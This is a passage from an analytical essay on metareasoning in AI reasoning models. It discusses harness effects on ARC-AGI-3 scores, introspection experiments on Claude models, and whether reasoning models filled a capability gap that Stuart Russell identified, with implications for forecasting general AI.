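Dahal and colleagues recorded which earlier results each worker received, to see how much the agent built on its own work. On the proofs with Gemini, the Meta-Reasoning Agent produced about twice as many results as the simpler agent and about ten times as many links between them. The simpler agent could have passed on earlier results in the same way but mostly didn't. In one visual puzzle, it made six separate attempts and followed up on only four results. The Meta-Reasoning Agent made more attempts, connected later work to earlier findings and ended with three candidates to choose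 from.

Finding a right answer is only useful if the agent then submits it. The group separated the two with the formula

P(success) = P(found) × P(submitted | found).

If an agent finds a right answer in 80 percent of runs and submits it in three quarters of those, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. On the proofs with Gemini, the new design raised the probability of finding a right answer by 20 percentage points. It improved the choice of which answer to submit in only some settings.

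The controller was sometimes much better than the workers at judging their answers. On the proofs with Gemini, the controller's verdicts ranked a right answer above a wrong one 88 percent of the time, while the workers' own confidence did so 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The difference was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Summaries may also help, because models often have trouble finding relevant information in very long texts. On the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, the simpler agent's history grew to more than a million characters, while the controller's account of a run stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. But a summary can leave out something that later matters, and a wrong verdict in it can mislead every later stage. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than the simpler one, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested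 extra checking had unsettled correct answers.

The experiment can't show which part of the design helped, because the two agents differed in their stages, summaries and access to memory. The researchers did not train the controller. They wrote the four stages and fixed their order, and the model decided what to put in them. Russell said that nobody knew how to organize varied kinds of thinking. In this experiment, the researchers supplied a simple organization, and existing models could use it to choose among checking, repairing, combining and starting over.

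### What the harness remembers

The harness can affect results even when it doesn't tell the model what to think about. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

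The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve the games and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier material when a conversation gets long (compaction).

The two best scores came from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large or larger when the setting is the same. At max, the score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with OpenAI's features, and at high, the scores were 54.8 and 99.9 percent. Across settings, the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard harness but never fell below 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features, even with reasoning effort set to none. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning has less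 to work out again, and among the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with OpenAI's features.

The model did much of the management itself in either case. With the standard harness, it developed a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the remaining steps. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent with this harness. Since the harness was the same, the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent came from the change of model, though better notes were probably only one reason.

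In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program that found routes, then added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra created these new kinds of computation for the problem without being given a list of them, unlike Hamrick and colleagues' metacontroller, which was given a list of models of the physics. It built each one on what it had learned.

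Whether the 99.9 percent reflects Astra's ability to manage its thinking depends on what counts as the agent. Bounded optimality applies to the whole program that runs on the machine, including the harness, just as AlphaGo included the search rule that people had designed. If the question is what the model learned in training, features that engineers added should not count. But the standard harness also makes the model play like a person who forgets her reasoning after every move and has only her notes. Few people would consider her performance a fair measure of how well she normally directs her thoughts.

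Outsiders can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's features preserve, so they can't tell how much of the useful selection the model does and how much the surrounding software does. One test would be to give an older OpenAI model the same features. If its score rose almost as much as Astra's, most of the gain would come from the software. If its score rose only a little, Astra must be better at using what the software keeps.

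### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Russell remarked that people can partly choose their own thoughts. For example, a person can plan dinner while copying out a dull letter. The models in these experiments directed their thinking mostly by writing plans, notes or instructions to workers. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model can also direct its internal activity while writing about something unrelated.

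In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, he told them not to think about the word. He had already recorded the pattern in a model's hidden states when it was about to talk about the word, and he measured how closely the hidden states resembled that pattern while the model wrote the sentence.

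In every model, the pattern was stronger when Lindsey told the model to think about the word than when he told it not to. Most models represented the word more strongly than unrelated words even when told not to think about it. He got similar results by promising a reward for thinking about the word. Mentioning the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I often think about aquariums", had a much weaker effect or none, so the models were responding to more than the word's presence in the prompt.

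A model might have been preparing to say the word. In older models, the pattern lasted into the final layer, the last stage of processing before the model picks a token, which fits this explanation. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the text. Lindsey thinks the mechanism is probably similar to the one a model uses to talk about a subject, but in the newer models it can apparently operate without the model writing about that subject.

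An agent that manages its thinking also needs some access to what it is thinking. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time, even when the pattern was inserted at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that controlling an internal state may not require awareness of it.

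These models could therefore partly control what they represented internally, but the prompt told them what to think about, and thinking about aquariums did not improve the sentence. Russell wanted machines to choose thoughts that improve their decisions. Researchers could test this more closely by giving a model a puzzle, having it copy an unrelated text, and then asking for the answer at once. If the model did better after copying than without the delay, and better still when told to work on the puzzle while copying, it would have used silent thinking to improve its answer.

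## Did reasoning models supply the missing capability?

When Russell published his list in 2019, no language model could work on a problem for thousands of tokens, notice a mistake and try another approach. Reasoning models do this routinely, but they also repeatedly check easy sums and run out of tokens before finishing an exam. This mixed record is consistent with three positions: reasoning models supplied the capability Russell asked for, they supplied a crude version of it, or cheap computation made it unnecessary.

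### The case that they did

The argument that they supplied it has four steps.

1. Russell asked for a policy, possibly a learned one, that directs varied computation towards better decisions.

2. Reinforcement learning trains such a policy.

3. The policy works across many domains.

4. Nobody had to find a further concept to produce it.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should remove managing mental activity from the list of missing breakthroughs. Each claim is at least partly true but faces a serious objection.

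Russell asked for speed as well as direction. He wanted agents to concentrate on computations that quickly improve their decisions, and a model that has the answer after 39 tokens but keeps going until 901 doesn't do that. The best reply is that good direction already makes an agent much faster. Suppose a problem has 100 approaches, only one works, and each takes 500 tokens to try. A model that tries them in random order will write about 25,000 tokens on average to find the one that works. A model that always has the right approach somewhere among its first four will write about 1,250. If it then wastes another 1,250 on pointless checks, it is still ten times as fast. This reply works for a mathematician with no deadline, but not for Russell's driver, who has to stop thinking before the car reaches the moose.

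Russell also wrote that nobody *knew* how to organize such varied thinking, and in one sense nobody does now. In a 2023 CNN interview, he said of language models that "we have really no idea what's going on inside". If the missing breakthrough was a theory, reinforcement learning hasn't produced one. But Russell was listing obstacles to human-level AI, and people think at a human level without a theory of how they do it. The lack of a theory matters more if you need to predict how a model will use its thinking than if you only need it to think well.

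Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward does discourage some unnecessary reasoning, because every chain has a maximum length during training. This partly answers the usual objection to the claim that it trains such a policy, which is that an outcome reward doesn't penalize thinking. Detours lower the expected reward on hard problems, where they can use up tokens the model needs to finish, but not on easy problems, where it finishes far below the limit. A model trained this way should therefore waste the most tokens on easy problems, and R1 did write slightly more separate solutions for elementary-school questions than for competition ones. The limit is not very effective, though, since chains in the *StartLux-Decision* experiments often reached it unfinished when there was no length penalty.

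Learning from outcomes also takes a lot of practice. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million chains of thought in training, 16 for each of 32 questions per step. A right-or-wrong verdict on a chain carries at most one bit of information, however long the chain is. The researcher Toby Ord, cited by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that this training may be only a millionth as efficient in its use of computation as learning to predict text. The research organisation Epoch AI replied that the estimate is based on limited data from o1 and o3. Even if Ord is wrong by a factor of a thousand, models learn to direct their thinking much less efficiently than a child learning chess from her father.

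Training also favours tasks with answers that a program can check, which limits the claim about many domains. People in the industry had hoped that practice on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work. They had some reason to, since training models to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users ask for. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, practice on mathematics and code mostly didn't carry over in 2025. Models became much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but that didn't enable them to book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee of an AI company told the podcast's host that the experience had made him expect general AI later. Models began to work more independently around the end of the year, which the host attributed to training on tasks that require independent work.

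These failures are weak evidence about control of thinking, because a model that can't book a flight may be thinking about the right things but misreading the website. In the more relevant comparison with people thinking aloud, models, unlike people, managed their goals less as problems became more open-ended. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 point the other way, although players can see when they have won these games. The policy clearly works in the many domains that training has covered. It is much less certain whether a model can apply it to a new kind of problem, as people seem to do with each new game.

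The objection to the last step is that users and harnesses do part of the managing. A user picks the effort setting, a router may pick the model, and the harness determines what the model remembers. But a manager who asks for a rough figure by lunchtime also sets the level of effort, and her assistant can still be capable of managing his own time. Memory is stronger evidence for the objection, since a competent assistant keeps track of his own reasoning. Still, the objection shows only that the model lacks part of the capability when it runs alone. The parts people added, such as stored notes and a fixed cycle of assessing and choosing, are not new concepts.

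Some prominent researchers expect AI to need new concepts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that he would bet on another architecture that improves on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat from Altman's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build general AI. Altman's remark is weaker than Marcus's title suggests, because a better architecture could exist without being necessary for general AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes similar doubts from Yann LeCun and from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, but reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. None of the three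 ties his doubts to how models control their thinking, so they could all be right about general AI even if metareasoning is no longer a missing breakthrough.

### The case for a crude version

Someone who thinks reasoning models supplied a crude version of metareasoning can accept most of these replies. On this view, the models have a policy for directing their thinking, with the faults one would expect from the reward used to train it. They seldom weigh one question against another because most of their training problems came one at a time.

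Reasoning models' faults are almost the reverse of what *Human Compatible* would lead a reader to expect. Russell gave a one-sentence rule for when to stop thinking and treated the organization of many kinds of thinking as the mystery. Reasoning models switch between calculating, checking, backtracking and setting subgoals well enough to solve very hard problems, but they often keep going after they have finished an easy one. Their reward in training went up when they organized their thinking well, but usually not when they stopped at the right time.

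Whether "crude" means unfinished or fundamentally limited depends on how models respond to training for the missing parts. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues tried to teach models to share a budget well by making their rewards depend on it. If such training works, only the training was lacking. If models still divide effort badly after a lot of it, some further idea is probably missing. The evidence so far is thin and somewhat discouraging. De Sabbata and colleagues' length penalty made the larger of their two models think less about everything without making it more selective, and more capable models in *R³-Bench* came no closer to the best use of their budgets than less capable ones.

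Most experiments compare how models divide their effort with an ideal division, often one calculated with hindsight. But Russell's subject was human-level AI, and people fall short of that ideal too. Many students, for example, spend too long on the first page of an exam. Giving people and models the same exams, with the same points, would show whether models divide their effort worse than people do or only worse than the theory's ideal.

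### The case that cheap computation bypassed the problem

An agent has to manage its thinking because it doesn't have enough computation to think about everything. If computation becomes cheap enough, an agent can perform well despite wasting it, and metareasoning only saves money. AlphaGo is the precedent, since it beat Lee Sedol with a search that Russell considered extremely inefficient.

According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question in late 2024 to pass ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles in the ARC series, and matched the result a year later for $11 per question. Hardware didn't become 400 times cheaper in that year, so most of the saving must have come from models that needed less computation, or cheaper computation, to find the same answers. Some of the saving may have come from better control of thinking. If so, the lower price is partly evidence that models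 solved the metareasoning problem rather than avoided it.

Supporters of the bypass can also point to Ord's analysis, which 80,000 Hours summarizes as showing that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. On this reading, the models mostly just did more. The trouble is that training and longer thinking multiply each other's effects, so there may be no single right way to divide the credit. Suppose a model gets these scores:

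| | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10 | 15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 30 | 75 |

The total improvement is 65 points. Longer thinking adds 45 points (69 percent of the total) for the trained model but only 5 points (8 percent) for the untrained one. Both calculations are correct, because longer thinking can account for two-thirds of the improvement even if it would have been nearly useless without the training. GPT-4o's small gain from voting over many answers suggests a similar pattern.

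Cost and chip supply also limit test-time compute. The podcast's host argued in January 2026 that developers could afford to raise thinking time from nothing to about a minute, but that the world didn't have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes on every ordinary question. Some agents already cost as much per hour as a human programmer. In a February update, he added Epoch AI's reply that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year.

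Cheap computation can make it unnecessary to stop thinking about a single question at the right moment, but even prices that fall that fast wouldn't replace good judgement about which of many possibilities to examine. If a problem offers ten plausible moves at every step, looking one step further ahead by brute force takes ten times as much computation. A tenfold fall in price every year would then pay for one extra step a year, and Russell was worried about agents whose decisions have consequences over billions of steps.

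### Two imagined systems

Two hypothetical systems help distinguish the positions. One thinks for exactly a million tokens about every question and is always right. The other allocates its thinking perfectly but reasons poorly.

The million-token system uses as many tokens on 2 + 3 as on an unsolved problem in mathematics, so it has no control over how long it thinks. It would still be extremely useful to anyone who could wait. Each answer would cost about $40 at roughly the per-token cost of Claude Opus 5.5 at its max setting in Weston and colleagues' experiment, which is very little to pay for a cure for a disease, though far too much for adding two numbers.

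Suppose such a system has to find a proof of 50 steps within its million tokens, with ten plausible moves at each step. There are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, and at 100 tokens per step it can write only 10,000 steps, so it can't succeed every time by trying everything. To do so, it must be extraordinarily good at picking which moves deserve attention and at learning from the ones that fail. Russell said nobody knew how to arrange this part of mental management. On hard problems, the system would therefore have bypassed only the need to decide when to stop, although someone who believes that computation bypassed the whole problem might offer it as the perfect example.

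A perfect allocator always picks the computation that will improve its decision most, and it stops when nothing more is worth doing. It can still make algebra mistakes and misread half the questions on an exam. If the exam has 20 questions, such an allocator recognises the two it has a real chance of solving, works on those and leaves the rest blank. It scores 10 percent, and no other division of its effort would have scored more. Its metareasoning is flawless, but it may still fall well short of bounded optimality, because the same machine could perhaps run a program that is better at algebra.

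High scores alone don't show that reasoning models supplied the capability, because a system can score 10 percent while rationing its thinking perfectly, or 100 percent without rationing it at all. High scores on hard problems are better evidence of how well a system directs its thinking, because no system can reach them by brute force within a realistic number of tokens.

Today's reasoning models resemble the million-token system more than the perfect allocator. They are good at directing their thinking within a problem, at least in subjects they have trained on, but poor at rationing it. The claim that they supplied the capability is therefore roughly right if Russell's phrase means direction, as he described it in the getAbstract interview, but wrong if it also covers speed and the division of effort, as it does in his book. By the book's definition, the crude version best describes what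 has arrived. The bypass describes only the case of a user with one question, no deadline and enough money.

### What Russell has said since

Russell has said little about managing mental activity since 2019. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he wrote that it was too optimistic to think general AI needed only more data or computing power. He named language understanding, decisions over long timescales and the cumulative use of knowledge as areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs. These are the other three items on his earlier list, without managing mental activity. He offered them as examples, so the omission doesn't prove he had changed his mind.

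In the essay, Russell also thought it likely that within a decade the field would move back from pure deep learning towards systems built from modules with clear meanings, based on logic and probability. Four years later the leading systems are still large neural networks, though developers increasingly surround them with ordinary programs. In the 2023 CNN interview, he compared language models to one piece of a jigsaw puzzle and said researchers didn't know how to fit it to the others because they hadn't worked out its shape.

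Russell's fullest comments since reasoning models appeared come from an interview with the investor Anirudh Suri in *AI Futures*, a podcast made with the Indian government and published in February 2026. Hindustan Times published edited excerpts as *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*. Russell first said that the past year had produced systems that can handle more complex problems than simple language models can, presumably meaning reasoning models. He then said that general AI was still several major breakthroughs away and that he had never believed scaling up language models and computing power would produce real intelligence.

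According to an unsigned summary on the website Stellar Moments, Russell described how the argument for scaling had moved from bigger language models to reasoning models, which use more computation to explore more paths of reasoning, and rejected both versions with "No, that's not correct." In the newspaper's excerpts, he uses very similar words about language models and computing power but never mentions reasoning models by name. The only evidence that he specifically rejected scaling reasoning models is therefore one second-hand account, although it fits everything else he said.

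Even if the summary is accurate, Russell was denying that scaling reasoning models will lead to general AI. He could believe, without contradiction, that they manage their mental activity fairly well and that other breakthroughs are still missing. The summary's description of reasoning models also fits voting over many chains of thought better than it fits o1, which learned to think more productively within one chain.

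His main argument was about a different limitation. He said the field is stuck training circuits, meaning networks of elements with adjustable connections, when programs are much more expressive. A circuit has fixed wiring, so one built to add 20-digit numbers can't add 21-digit ones. A short program can add numbers of any length because it can repeat the same step as often as needed. Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* reports his view that program-based approaches would also need far less energy and data.

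Reasoning models weaken part of this argument. The network that computes each token is a circuit in Russell's sense, but a reasoning model reads its own tokens back and runs the network again, thousands of times if necessary. The network and its chain of thought together work more like a program with a loop, and models that write and run code also use actual programs. This doesn't answer his complaint, reported in the summary, that current systems may need four or five billion examples to learn what a person learns from four or five. R1-Zero learned to control its thinking from 5.3 million chains of thought, which suggests that the complaint applies to metareasoning too.

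### What the case shows for forecasting

Reasoning models seem to count against Russell's forecast that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, because developers built them mostly from existing methods. DeepSeek followed the same two stages as AlphaGo's designers, imitation and then reinforcement learning, but used written text in place of Go games. *Selecting Computations* had formally described thinking as a series of moves more than a decade earlier. Developers had mainly lacked a model with a large enough stock of useful thoughts to choose from, and they got one by training on vast amounts of text.

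However, Russell allowed that a breakthrough could come from combining existing ideas. In *Human Compatible*, he wrote that the discovery of actions, the most important item on his list, could arrive at any moment "just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way". By that standard, reasoning models may well contain a breakthrough, and their gains did not come from computing power alone. The case suggests that a missing capability need not wait for a new theory, and that it may be close even if nobody can yet explain how to build it.

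Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came much closer to predicting what happened. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that models could use only a few minutes of thought on a problem, and that fairly modest changes might let them use much more. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning could teach models to plan and to correct their mistakes. OpenAI announced o1 three months later. The forecast was good, but it was much easier to make three months ahead than five years ahead. He had also left OpenAI only that spring, so he may have known where its research was heading.

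Many forecasters then changed their expectations about general AI a great deal in response to the new models. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought general AI was probably three to five years away. 80,000 Hours reports that the estimate from users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026. The expected wait grew from six and a half years to almost eight while models kept improving.

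The host gave two main reasons for the reversal. The benefits had not spread to tasks that are hard to check, and developers could not keep multiplying thinking time as they had when they started from almost nothing. Both are limits of this particular way of managing thinking, and people who treated o1 as a general ability to think well would have missed them. By February 2026 opinion had turned optimistic again, after Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at long programming tasks. The host suspected that people had overreacted both times, and said he didn't know whether progress in the underlying technology had really sped up.

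A list like Russell's suggests a smaller reaction to the arrival of any one breakthrough. Suppose four breakthroughs are missing, and each arrives independently, with the same chance every year and an average wait of ten years. The expected wait for all four is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 20.8 years. If one arrives today, the expected wait for the other three is about 18.3 years. That is only two and a half years sooner, because the date depends on whichever breakthrough comes last.

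The calculation assumes that one breakthrough doesn't help with the others, which is probably false here. Large language models brought much of the progress on language and common sense, and they also generated the thoughts that reinforcement learning taught reasoning models to choose among. A system that reasons well may also help researchers find whatever is still missing. If reasoning models halved the average wait for each of the remaining three breakthroughs, the total wait would fall from 18.3 years to 9.2. Forecasters should therefore have based their response to o1 more on how much it would speed up research on the remaining breakthroughs than on whether it completed an item on Russell's list.
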